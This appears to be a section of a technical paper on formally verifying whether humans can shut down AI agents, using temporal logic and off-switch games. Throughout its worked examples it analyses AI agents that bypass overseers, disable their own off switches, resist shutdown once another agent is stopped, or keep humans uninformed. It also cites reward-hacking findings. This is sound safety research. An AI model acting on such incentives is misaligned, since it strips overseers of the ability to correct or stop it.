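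The theorem does not cover language models that plan a route from a description of the grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the detour over the button under all three baseline methods. It took the direct route once it could revise its own written rules after warnings that a step had been dangerous. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the estimated maximum for safety in the same world, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. A good score in this world is therefore weak evidence that a model is indifferent to interruption.

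### Interruption and permanent shutdown

R can leave the state *stopped*, unlike the off states of the earlier examples. To keep R stopped, H has to press at every step, and every press has to work. With θ = 0.9, the probability of keeping R stopped is 0.9 for one step, 0.81 for two, 0.729 for three and about 0.35 for ten. H can therefore be almost sure of stopping R at some point but cannot keep it stopped forever. Even in the stopped state, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥*d*(G *stopped*) is false for every *d* above 0.

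The rising θ in Orseau and Armstrong's two schedules does not change this. Failures become rarer, but so slowly that if H presses at every step, infinitely many presses will fail. The proof for Q-learning relies on those failures, because if the override policy makes R stand still, R can try its other actions only when the override fails.

One can model permanent shutdown by letting the override lead to an off state that R never leaves. The probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then apply to F *off* as well. But the theorems about Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa no longer apply, because no other state is reachable from *off*. The definition of safe interruptibility also becomes too weak, because every policy earns the same once R is off for good, so even a learner that resisted until the last moment counts as optimal in the limit. A useful criterion for permanent shutdown must concern what R does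 before the first press that works.

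## Limiting the AI to moves it has reason to make

In the off-switch game, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false at the start even when R's incentives favor waiting. Anyone who trusts R to follow its incentives will find the formula too strict. One way to relax it is to delete the moves that R has no reason to make and check the formula in the remaining game structure.

### Three readings of "whatever the AI does"

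In plain ATL, "whatever the AI does" covers every move available to R. The phrase can be limited to R's rational moves, meaning those that are optimal given R's beliefs, or to the one policy that R actually follows. When the players' best moves depend on one another, the rational moves are those that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

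Logicians have extended ATL to cover the two narrower readings. *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) covers a fixed policy by adding an operator that means "if this agent were committed to that strategy, the following would hold". To evaluate it, one deletes every transition in which the agent departs from the strategy and checks the rest of the formula in the reduced structure. In the paper's example, three agents can load, unload, fuel and fly a rocket between London and Paris. Two of them cannot guarantee that a cargo reaches Paris, because the third might interfere, but they can if the third commits to doing nothing. Similarly, H cannot force shutdown at the start of the off-switch game, but can if R commits to waiting.

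The operator requires a strategy that picks one move in each state, but many learned policies choose among several at random. Suppose R waits 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise bypasses H. Because R can still bypass H, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is still false, but the probabilistic formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.999(F *off*) is true.

*Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play* (Bulling, Jamroga and Dix, 2008) proposes a logic whose formulas can specify which combinations of strategies count as plausible. One can then ask what a coalition can achieve if all players keep to plausible strategies. The answer depends heavily on the standard of rationality. In one of the paper's examples, one player proposes how to divide two one-euro coins and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The game has 24 combinations of strategies, of which 9 are Nash equilibria.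 Only 2 of those are subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies would still form an equilibrium from any later point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true for every move available to R, it is also true for every rational move and for any fixed policy, since these narrower readings only remove some of R's moves. But if it is true only for rational moves, it may be false for R's actual policy, which may not be rational. Training might, for instance, leave R with a habit of bypassing H when waiting would be better.

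### Rational verification

*Rational verification* means checking what happens in a system whose participants pursue their own goals. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) expresses each player's goal as a temporal formula. The task is then to check whether a given property holds on some run, or on every run, that results from a Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that other runs are not relevant because they involve irrational choices. Their software tool, EVE, carries out both checks.

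To see how the goals matter, suppose that H's goal in the off-switch game is F *off*, and let *asked* and *acted* label the states with those names.

| R's goal | R's moves in equilibrium | Does F *off* hold? |
|---|---|---|
| F *acted* | bypass | on no equilibrium run |
| F *asked* | wait | on every equilibrium run |
| none | bypass, wait, quit | on some equilibrium runs |

If R's goal is to have the act carried out, it bypasses H, because H would press the switch if asked. If its goal is only to consult H, it waits, and H turns it off. If R has no goal, any of its moves can be part of an equilibrium. A safety requirement should therefore hold in every equilibrium, because an R that is indifferent to shutdown, and may well prevent it, can satisfy a requirement that F *off* hold in at least one equilibrium.

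Rational verification predicts whether shutdown will happen, not whether H can force it. Suppose R's goal is F *asked* and H's goal is F *acted*. In equilibrium R asks and H allows the act, so no equilibrium run satisfies F *off*, although H could have pressed the switch. To test whether H can force shutdown, one can use the equilibria only to restrict R's moves and leave H free to make any move.

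The result also depends on the kind of equilibrium. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) favours subgame-perfect equilibria for games in which players move in sequence, because Nash equilibria can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. The off-switch game has such a Nash equilibrium even if H is perfectly rational. In the worked case, where the act is worth +10 or −10, H might plan to press the switch either way. Waiting is then worth 0 to R and bypassing is worth 2, so R bypasses. Because R never waits, H gains nothing by changing the plan, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But it relies on H's plan to stop even a good act, which a rational H would not carry out. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, R waits and H presses only if the act is bad. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is therefore false if R may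 make any move that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, but true if R may make only moves that belong to a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Assuming rationality also makes the check harder to compute. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem if players may have any goal that standard temporal logic can express. For some restricted kinds of goals, the time grows only polynomially as long as the number of players is fixed.

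### The off-switch game with optimal moves only

A goal that each run either satisfies or fails cannot represent R's uncertainty about the act's value. But R makes only one choice in the off-switch game, so one can calculate the expected utility of each of its moves, delete all but the best, and check the formula in the game that remains.

In the worked case with β = 10, waiting is worth 3.31, bypassing 2 and quitting 0. The AI is therefore limited to waiting, which takes play from *start* to *asked*, where H can press the switch. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is now true at *start*. With β = 30, H chooses correctly with probability 0.58, and waiting is worth only 1.83. The AI can then only bypass, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false.

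The parameter β, which had no effect on the formula in plain ATL, now determines whether it is true. As β rises, the formula becomes false at about 24.7, where R's incentive to defer, Δ, reaches 0. In this example, the restricted formula agrees with Δ except at that point, where the two moves tie. With other beliefs it can disagree, because R has two ways of not deferring.

### Quitting and ties

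If β is still 30 but R gives the act only a 0.4 probability of being good, R quits, because waiting is worth −0.17 and bypassing is worth −2. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is then true because R turns itself off whatever H does, but R has not deferred to H.

Δ is −0.17 here, as it was when the act had a 0.6 probability of being good. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves the general symmetry behind this match. Reversing the sign of every possible utility in R's beliefs leaves Δ unchanged, but an R that would have bypassed H quits instead. Δ therefore indicates whether R defers, but not whether an R that doesn't defer bypasses H or quits. The restricted formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* distinguishes bypassing from quitting, but not quitting from deferring.

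To test for deference, one can require that H be able to bring about either result:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *acted*

In the restricted structure, this is true only if R has no move left but waiting. Bypassing makes the first half false, and quitting makes the second half false.

| Probability that the act is good | β | R's optimal moves | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *acted* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | wait | true | true |
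| 0.6 | 24.7 | wait, bypass | false | true |
| 0.6 | 30 | bypass | false | true |
| 0.4 | 30 | quit | true | false |

In the row for β = 24.7, waiting and bypassing are equally good for R, so both moves remain, and H has no strategy that works against both. The same happens under utility indifference when disabling the button has no effect on R's utility. Nothing in R's utility function supports assuming that R breaks ties in H's favour.

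Near-ties are also risky if R's calculations are slightly wrong. A more cautious analyst can keep every move whose expected utility is within some margin ε of the best. With β = 10, waiting is better than bypassing by 1.31, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* remains true for any ε below 1.31. With β = 20, the difference is only 0.22, so a much smaller error could lead R to bypass H.

### The human that R expects

R waits at β = 10 because it expects H to allow a good act with probability 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.27. But the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* lets H play any strategy, and the strategy that makes it true is to press the switch whenever R asks. If R expected H to do that, waiting would be worth 0 and bypassing 2, so R would bypass and H's strategy would fail.

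Models of the off-switch game usually calculate R's best move against a given description of H. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) assumes that H plays a fixed strategy, on the grounds that people are unlikely to understand an AI's model of the world and will choose among the options in front of them. Wängberg and colleagues instead make H a rational player with a random utility function, but R still responds to the choices it expects H to make.

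Brice and colleagues' definition of rational verification links R's choice to H's actual strategy. One player, the leader, follows a given strategy, and the property must hold for every rational response by the others. *Rational synthesis* is the related problem of deciding whether the leader has any strategy for which this is true.

With H as the leader, no strategy guarantees shutdown in the worked case, because H would have to press the switch for both values of U, and R would respond by bypassing. But H can guarantee that R goes off whenever the act is bad. If H presses only in that case, waiting is worth 6 to R, so R waits.

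R can still have reason to wait when H is too cautious. Suppose H stops every bad act and also stops good acts with probability *x*. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − *x*), which exceeds the value of bypassing H as long as *x* is below 2/3. R therefore still waits if H stops 60% of the good acts, but not if H stops all of them.

The appropriate method depends on what R knows about H. If R forms its expectations in advance and meets H only once, H can surprise it, so the restricted ability formula is correct. If R has already seen H refuse a thousand requests, or has read H's instructions, rational synthesis is more appropriate. If R and H interact many times, H may lose the power to force shutdown by using it too often.

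### Several AIs with their own incentives

When several AIs share an overseer, the best move for each may depend on what the others do. Agrawal and colleagues extend the off-switch game to this case. Two AIs, R₁ and R₂, simultaneously choose whether to bypass H, wait or quit. H then decides on any acts the AIs have left open, and again makes more mistakes when less is at stake. All players receive the same payoff, but the AIs may have different beliefs about it.

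An AI is *individually corrigible* if, when the other AI quits, it expects at least as much from waiting as from bypassing or quitting. If its belief about the value of its own act is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, for example, the AI defers if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling σ quadruples the width of this range, and doubling β halves it.

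The proof for positive μ uses the fact that

Δ = −E[U/(1 + e^(U/β))].

The fraction equals e^(−U/2β) times U/(e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). Multiplying a normal density by e^(−U/2β) gives, up to a constant, another normal density whose mean is lower by σ²/(2β). The remaining function takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average is zero when the new mean is zero, which happens at μ = σ²/(2β). Δ is positive below this value and negative above it. The result for negative μ follows from the symmetry between bypassing and quitting.

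A group is *corrigible* if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a Nash equilibrium for all the AIs to wait.
2. In every Nash equilibrium, each AI expects at least as much from waiting as from its other moves.

The definition considers only equilibria in which each AI makes a definite move, and for some beliefs no such equilibrium exists. The second condition is then automatically true, but the first is false, so the group does not count as corrigible. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls the problem of such automatic truths the "temptation of chaos". In Brice's example, a player always receives 0, yet its strategy counts as guaranteeing more than 1 because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice proposes considering the responses that are as rational as possible, which means letting the other players fall short of their best responses by the smallest margin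 for which an equilibrium exists.

Dable-Heath and colleagues define corrigibility more strictly: a game is corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both AIs to ask for supervision. They also find that an AI may become more willing to accept supervision as H becomes less rational. This happens in a case where the AIs don't know which of two games they are in. In one, each AI has a best move regardless of what the other does. In the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, at least one AI could always do better by switching its move.

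### When individual deference is enough

Individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility if utilities are additive, meaning that the value of both acts together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any beliefs with well-defined averages, and their argument extends to any number of AIs. The noisy H chooses each combination of acts with a probability proportional to e^(utility/β). With additive utilities, this expression splits into one factor for each act, so H in effect decides about each act separately. For each AI, the other's choice therefore adds the same amount to every option and cannot change which is best.

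This result can fail with even a small departure from additivity. Let σ and β be 1, and suppose the two acts together bring an extra benefit of 0.15. An AI with μ = 0.4 is individually corrigible, since 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. But if the other AI acts, the first AI's act adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average, which exceeds the threshold, so the first AI bypasses H.

In a longer example, each of two AIs controls an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's separate profit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each AI expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's. Both σ and β are 1. Both AIs are individually corrigible because 0.48 is below 0.5. The table gives R₁'s expected payoff, then R₂'s.

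| | R₂ bypasses | R₂ waits | R₂ quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ bypasses | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| R₁ waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| R₁ quits | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If R₂ waits, R₁ gets 0.41 by bypassing H and 0.39 by waiting. If R₁ bypasses H, R₂ gets 0.10 by bypassing too and 0.03 by waiting. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to bypass H. Each AI launches its own campaign because waiting would let H run only the other campaign, which the AI expects to lose money.

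The threshold explains why the budget matters. If R₂ acts, R₁'s campaign changes the total profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' profits. R₁ expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96, or about 0.38. The variance is 0.32, which gives a threshold of 0.16. The expected change is above this threshold, so R₁ is too confident about the effect of its campaign to leave the decision to a noisy H. If the total profit were the sum of the two campaigns' profits, both AIs would wait, given the same beliefs.

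The failure occurs only if H makes mistakes. A perfectly rational H chooses the best combination still available, and waiting leaves more combinations available, so neither AI can lose by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report failures for several other non-additive rules, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two utilities.

### What ability formulas assume about groups

An ability formula such as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* needs no separate definition of group behaviour, because it already requires H's strategy to work against every combination of moves by all the AIs, including joint plans. In plain ATL, how the profits combine does not matter. Either AI can launch its campaign without asking, so H cannot force either to stop, whether or not they would in fact wait. If only equilibrium moves are allowed, H can stop both campaigns when the profits add up and neither when they share the budget.

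A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one player could make by changing strategy alone. AIs that can cooperate may have further options, but these are not always bad for H. In the advertising example, R₁ and R₂ expect −0.10 and 0.10 if both bypass H, but 0.39 and 0.40 if both wait. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to wait. Without one, R₁ would still have an incentive to bypass H, because doing so would gain it an extra 0.02.

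### Stopping two AIs with one operator

H may be able to stop either of two AIs, R₁ and R₂, without being able to stop both. Suppose each AI has its own off switch, and H is a single operator who can press either switch in the first step but needs the second step to walk to the other. Each AI can disable its own switch, and the disabling takes effect one step later. Let *off₁* be true when R₁ is off, and *off₂* when R₂ is off.

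Both ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off₁* and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off₂* are true, because H can press either switch immediately. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F(*off₁* ∧ *off₂*) is false, because whichever AI H leaves running can disable its own switch before H reaches it. The first two formulas depend on different strategies, and H has time to carry out only one.

Restricting the AIs to rational moves may not help. Suppose each AI's job is worth 10, disabling its switch lowers its utility by 1, and it puts the chance that H will stop it at 5 per cent. Leaving the switch alone is worth 9.5 and disabling it at most 9, so neither AI disables its switch at first. Once H stops one AI, the other raises its estimate to 50 per cent. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 5 and disabling it is worth 9, so the remaining AI has a reason to resist, which a test of each AI on its own would miss.

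H can stop both if the power to stop each one lasts:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off₁* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off₂*)

This means that in every state play can reach, H can force R₁ off and can force R₂ off. If AIs that are off stay off, H can stop both by following a strategy that stops R₁ and then one that stops R₂. The same argument works for any number of AIs and needs no assumption about their utilities, but it does not guarantee that H can stop them all quickly. If each switch takes one step to press and H has only ten steps, H can stop any ten of twenty AIs but not all twenty.

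A second operator would also solve the two-switch problem. If H₁ stands at one switch and H₂ at the other, they can press both in the first step, so ⟨⟨H₁,H₂⟩⟩F(*off₁* ∧ *off₂*) is true. Neither operator can guarantee this alone, since the other might not press.

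## Accounting for what the human knows and can carry out

ATL formulas account for the time a single operator needs to walk between two switches, but not for what H knows. Suppose R's off switch is a keypad that accepts one of 10,000 four-digit codes, and H doesn't know the code and has only one attempt. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is still true because one of H's 10,000 moves leads to the off state, so H has a winning strategy, even though H could find it only by luck.

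### Strategies that a person can follow

To describe H's knowledge, one adds to the game structure a record of which states H cannot tell apart. The keypad game then has 10,000 initial states, one for each possible code, and they all look the same to H. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2015), in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, require strategies to be uniform, so H has to make the same move in all 10,000 states. This allows a strategy such as "enter 4071" but rules out "enter the right code", which would require a different move in each state.

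Uniformity alone doesn't solve the problem. If the right code happens to be 4071, the uniform strategy "enter 4071" turns R off. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) therefore distinguishes two kinds of ability:

- *objective* ability: the player has a uniform strategy that works from the actual state;
- *subjective* ability: the player has a uniform strategy that works from every state the player considers possible, so the player knows that it works.

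Subjective ability is the usual choice in ATL. The paper compares it to playing bridge or poker, where a player looks for a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. With one attempt at the keypad, H has the objective ability to turn R off but not the subjective ability.

Some versions of ATL also have a knowledge operator, as *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) explains. K_H φ means that H knows φ, and it is true when φ holds in every state that H cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the ability bracket stands for objective ability, K_H⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is true at the keypad, because H knows that some code would work, even though H does not know which one.

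If H has unlimited attempts, H can enter all the codes in turn and is guaranteed to turn R off within 10,000 steps. This requires memory, because the keypad looks the same after every failed attempt and a uniform strategy that depends only on the current state would enter the same code every time. Memory makes no difference to plain ATL formulas under full information, but under limited information it can change whether they hold, and it makes checking them undecidable in general.

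A group can also have a winning strategy without knowing it. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, two cars at an intersection can each drive in or out, and neither can see the other. They collide only if both are inside and leave at the same moment. Suppose both start outside and the goal is for them to collide. If each follows the rule "drive in when outside, drive out when inside", they enter together, leave together and collide. But if one car had started inside, the same rule would make them swap places forever. No other memoryless rule could work, because both cars have to enter and both have to leave. Since neither car knows where the other is, they lack the subjective ability to collide. Two operators who have to release two levers at the same moment without seeing each other could be in the same position.

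### A harmful act that looks harmless

In the off-switch game H knows U, the value of the act. Suppose now that H does not. R has asked for permission, and the state *asked* has two copies that look the same to H. In one the act is harmless and U is +10. In the other it is harmful and U is −10, and the label *harmful* is true. Consider two requirements, the second of which needs ATL\*:

- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*: "H can force shutdown."
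- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(F *off* ↔ *harmful*): "H can ensure that R goes off if the act is harmful, and only then."

| Requirement | any strategy | uniform, objective | uniform, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| force shutdown | true | true | true |
| force shutdown exactly when the act is harmful | true | true | false |

Pressing turns R off in both copies, so H knows how to force shutdown. To stop only harmful acts, H would have to press in one copy and allow in the other. H has the objective ability to do this because each copy has a right move, but H does not know how to do it because neither move is right in both. If the game starts before Nature chooses U, uniformity alone makes the property false, because there is only one initial state and H's strategy has to work for both of Nature's choices.

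H's ignorance also affects R's incentives. Suppose H and R both give the act a 0.6 probability of being harmless. A rational H expects the act to be worth 2 and allows it, so waiting is worth 2 to R, the same as bypassing H. The incentive to defer, Δ, falls from 4 to 0, although H has as much power to turn R off as before.

A gauge that shows whether the act is harmful would make the selective requirement true in every column. A report from R would not, even if R knew the answer, because the requirement has to hold even if R lies. The report would only make true the weaker formula ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩(F *off* ↔ *harmful*), which assumes that R cooperates. If R can tamper with the gauge, the gauge is no better than R's report.

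### When the AI knows something the human does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives both players private information. Nature draws a state of the world, and H and R each observe some part of it. They then play the off-switch game, in which H is perfectly rational. The solution is the optimal pair of policies, the one with the highest expected payoff.

In its main example, H wants to delete some files. H's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and R has code that works on only one of them. H knows the version and R knows which version the code needs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

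| | code for 1.0 | code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| H has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| H has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The wrong code crashes version 1.0 but merely fails on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

If R always waits, H presses the off switch on version 1.0, where allowing the code to run is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, and allows the code on version 2.0, where it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the optimal policy pair, H follows the same policy, but R waits only when it has the code for 2.0 and runs the code for 1.0 immediately. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

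R's incentive to defer therefore depends on what R has seen. If R has seen the code for 2.0, waiting is worth 2.5 and the alternatives are worth 0, so Δ is 2.5. If R has seen the code for 1.0, H would stop the code on the version where it works and allow it on the version where it fails. Waiting is then worth −0.5 and bypassing is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. R avoids the off switch even though H makes the best possible use of what H knows.

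The original off-switch game gave a different result because R knew nothing that H did not. The paper proves more generally that if R's observations add nothing to H's, some optimal pair has R always wait, even if H doesn't know the full state either. It also proves that if H's observations add nothing to R's, some optimal pair has R never wait.

### Why more information can reduce deference

One might expect R to defer more as H learns more. This can fail, as a variant with three equally likely versions shows:

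| | code A | code B |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If H sees only the first digit of the version number, H allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise. R waits for H's decision with both kinds of code, and the expected payoff is 1. If H sees the whole number, H also allows the code on version 1.1, because it is worth 0.5 there on average, but this is the wrong choice for code A. For code A, waiting is now worth (−2 + 3)/3, or about 0.33, and running it at once is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3, or about 0.67. R therefore runs code A without waiting for H. Allowing version 1.1 is still right for code B, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

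More information lets the players run the code in a new set of cases, here every case except the one worth −5. Depending on the payoffs, R may have to defer to the human more or less often so that the code runs in the new best set of cases. In another of the paper's examples, R waits more often after it learns to distinguish "some" bugs in a program from "many". Extra information never lowers the expected payoff of the optimal pair.

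The same is true of messages. Suppose R encounters jobs of types a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and H observes which of four equally likely conditions holds.

| Condition | job a | job b | job c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

These payoffs come from the paper's own example, except that it has 2 in place of the 3, which leaves the two best policies exactly tied when R has two messages. R always waits with jobs a and b. With job c, its best move depends on how many different messages it can send along with a request:

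| Messages | H allows job c in | value of waiting with c | value of bypassing with c | R's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | condition 4 | 5 | 4.75 | wait |
| 2 | conditions 2 and 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | bypass |
| 3 | conditions 3 and 4 | 5.75 | 4.75 | wait |

With only one message available, H learns nothing about which job R has, so H allows a job only in condition 4, where all of them are good. With two messages, R does best to separate a from b, since confusing those two causes a large loss. Job c then has to share a message with one of them, say b. Because H allows b in condition 2, H also allows c there, which causes a loss, and H stops c in condition 3, where c would have been useful. R does better by not asking about c at all. With three messages, R can name every job and goes back to always waiting.

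Job c can be made arbitrarily common in the paper's construction, so allowing one additional message can change R from always deferring to almost never deferring. If R can tell H everything it has observed, R always defers in some optimal pair of policies. R may defer less when it can share only part of its observations than when it can share nothing.

The optimal pair maximises H's payoff by definition, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that it still matters when R bypasses H, because the payoff function may not capture everything H cares about. If it doesn't, an R that skips the question for a gain of 0.25 is relying only on the preferences that the function does capture. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice.

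### What ability formulas show in the same game

In both the file-deletion game and the original, the plain formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false at the start and true once R has asked. Pressing works on both versions and with either code, so changing what the players know affects neither result.

The effect of private information shows only in properties that require more than shutdown. Let *incompatible* be true when the code doesn't fit H's version. After R has asked, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(F *off* ↔ *incompatible*) is false because, as with the harmful act, H cannot tell good code from bad on either version. Even H and R together cannot guarantee this result from the start. Each kind of code should run on one version and not on the other, so R would have to leave the decision to H for both kinds, and H still couldn't tell them apart. If R can attach one of two messages to its request, ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩(F *off* ↔ *incompatible*)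 becomes true, because R can name the code and H can compare it with the version. The expected payoff then rises to 2.

Information and free messages can only help with such formulas. A player who can distinguish more states can still ignore the difference, so every strategy that was uniform before is still uniform. But the tables show that deference can fall when information increases. Giving H a better display therefore will not weaken H's abilities, but it may not make R more willing to ask.

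Ability formulas can also reflect how serious a bypass is. Let *crash* be true after the wrong code has run on version 1.0. In plain ATL, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬*crash* is false at the start, because R can run the code for 2.0 without asking. The formula is true if R is limited to its policy in the optimal pair, because the only code R then runs without asking cannot cause a crash, and H can press on version 1.0 when R asks about the other kind. Under the same policy, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is still false at the start, so H can always prevent the worst outcome even though it cannot always stop R.

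In the optimal pair, R asks only about code for 2.0, so an H who knows R's policy can infer from a request which code it is. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) discusses whether a logic should count such inferences as knowledge. One option is to let a player eliminate every history inconsistent with another player's strategy. Then H, once asked, knows whether the code is compatible. The other option is to ignore R's strategy, which fits the requirement that H succeed whatever R does. H then doesn't know whether the code is compatible. Ignoring R's strategy is safer if R's policy may change. After an update that makes R ask about both kinds of code, an H who still relied on the old inference would allow the code for 1.0 on version 2.0.

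### People who do not work out the best policy

All this assumes that H can find the optimal policy. But deciding whether any pair of policies achieves a given expected payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* therefore also considers an H who uses only H's own observations and infers nothing from R having asked. The paper cites experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead in games.

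Giving this simpler H more information can still make R defer less, and it can now also lower the payoff. In one example, the expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when H can distinguish three situations instead of two. H then stops every act in a situation where acts are bad on average. If H could distinguish only two situations, it would allow those acts, and R, which can tell the good ones from the bad, would quit when the act is bad. R would therefore have a reason to keep H uninformed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally.

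Another approach, in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima, 2023), counts a strategy towards H's ability only if a computer program can carry it out within a given limit, such as a running time polynomial in the size of the problem. Players limited to polynomial time can do strictly less than players allowed exponential time. This limit is sensible for software, but a procedure that takes a computer one second may take a person far too long in an emergency.

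### Short rules, costs and budgets

*Natural strategies* are closer to instructions printed beside a switch. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this move". The player follows the first rule that applies. The last rule has no condition, so some rule always applies. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. For players with memory, the conditions may describe the history so far instead of only the current state.

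*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with two others in a logic called HumanATL[F]. Every move uses part of the player's budget, which is never refilled, and labels can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An ability bracket carries two limits, *k* on the complexity of the strategy and *b* on the total budget it uses. In the paper's test case, a drone has to carry an object to a safe zone while avoiding a pursuer. It succeeds with a two-rule strategy, moving right or climbing depending on how close the pursuer is. The two moves use 3 and 2 units, which exhausts its budget of 5.

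A shutdown requirement in this style is

⟨⟨H⟩⟩(*k* ≤ 3, *b* ≤ 5) F *off*

or "H can stop R by following rules with at most three symbols in their conditions, at a total cost of at most 5". Suppose the off switch is a lever behind a locked panel. Turning the key costs 2, pulling the lever costs 3 and doing nothing is free. These rules turn R off:

1. If the panel is *unlocked*, pull the lever.
2. Otherwise, turn the key.

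Each condition is a single symbol, counting "otherwise" as one, so the complexity is 2. The cost up to shutdown is 2 + 3 = 5, which just fits the budget, so the requirement is met.

Now suppose R can relock the panel once before H reaches the lever. The same rules still work, but H has to turn the key twice and the cost rises to 7. If R can relock it 50 times, the cost is 51 × 2 + 3 = 105. Plain ATL counts H as able to force shutdown in all these cases, because H eventually wins. The budget distinguishes cases where R can make the switch slightly annoying to use from cases where R can make it exhausting.

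Degrees of truth are useful when R can be partly off. Suppose a pause button on the outside of the panel costs 1 and stops R's actions but leaves some of its processes running, and the modeller gives *off* the value 0.6 in the paused state. The value of the formula is the highest degree that some permitted strategy guarantees against every behaviour of R. If R cannot lock the panel again, the values are:

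| *k* | *b* | best H can do | value of F *off* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | unlock the panel and pull the lever | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | pause | 0.6 |
| 1 | 5 | pause | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

With *k* = 1, H's strategy can contain only one rule, but unlocking the panel and pulling the lever are two different moves. The value 0.6 means that H can certainly bring R to a state that counts as 60 per cent off, not that H succeeds with probability 0.6. The modeller has to justify that number.

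HumanATL[F] assumes that H can see the whole state. The strategy "If the act is *harmful*, press; otherwise, allow" is short and easy to carry out, but it is useless if H cannot tell whether the act is harmful. For rules that depend only on the current state, restricting the conditions to labels that H can observe solves this problem, because the strategy is then automatically uniform. A realistic requirement for a switch should therefore list the labels H can observe, as well as set *k* and *b*.

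### Limits on strategies and predictions of error

The off-switch game represents human weakness by β, which determines how often H chooses wrongly. The bounds *k* and *b* instead exclude strategies that are too complicated or too costly, and H is assumed to carry out any permitted strategy without error. With β = 10 and stakes of 10, an H who knows U chooses correctly only 73 per cent of the time, although the rule "if U is negative, press" is very simple. In HumanATL[F], this H still counts as fully able to stop the harmful act.

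The reverse can happen too. In the model with β, errors depend on the stakes and not on the difficulty of the task. If a harmful act would reduce utility by 100 instead of 10, H stops it with a probability of about 99.995 per cent, whether stopping it takes one button press or fifty steps. A limit on *k* would rule out the fifty-step procedure however high the stakes.

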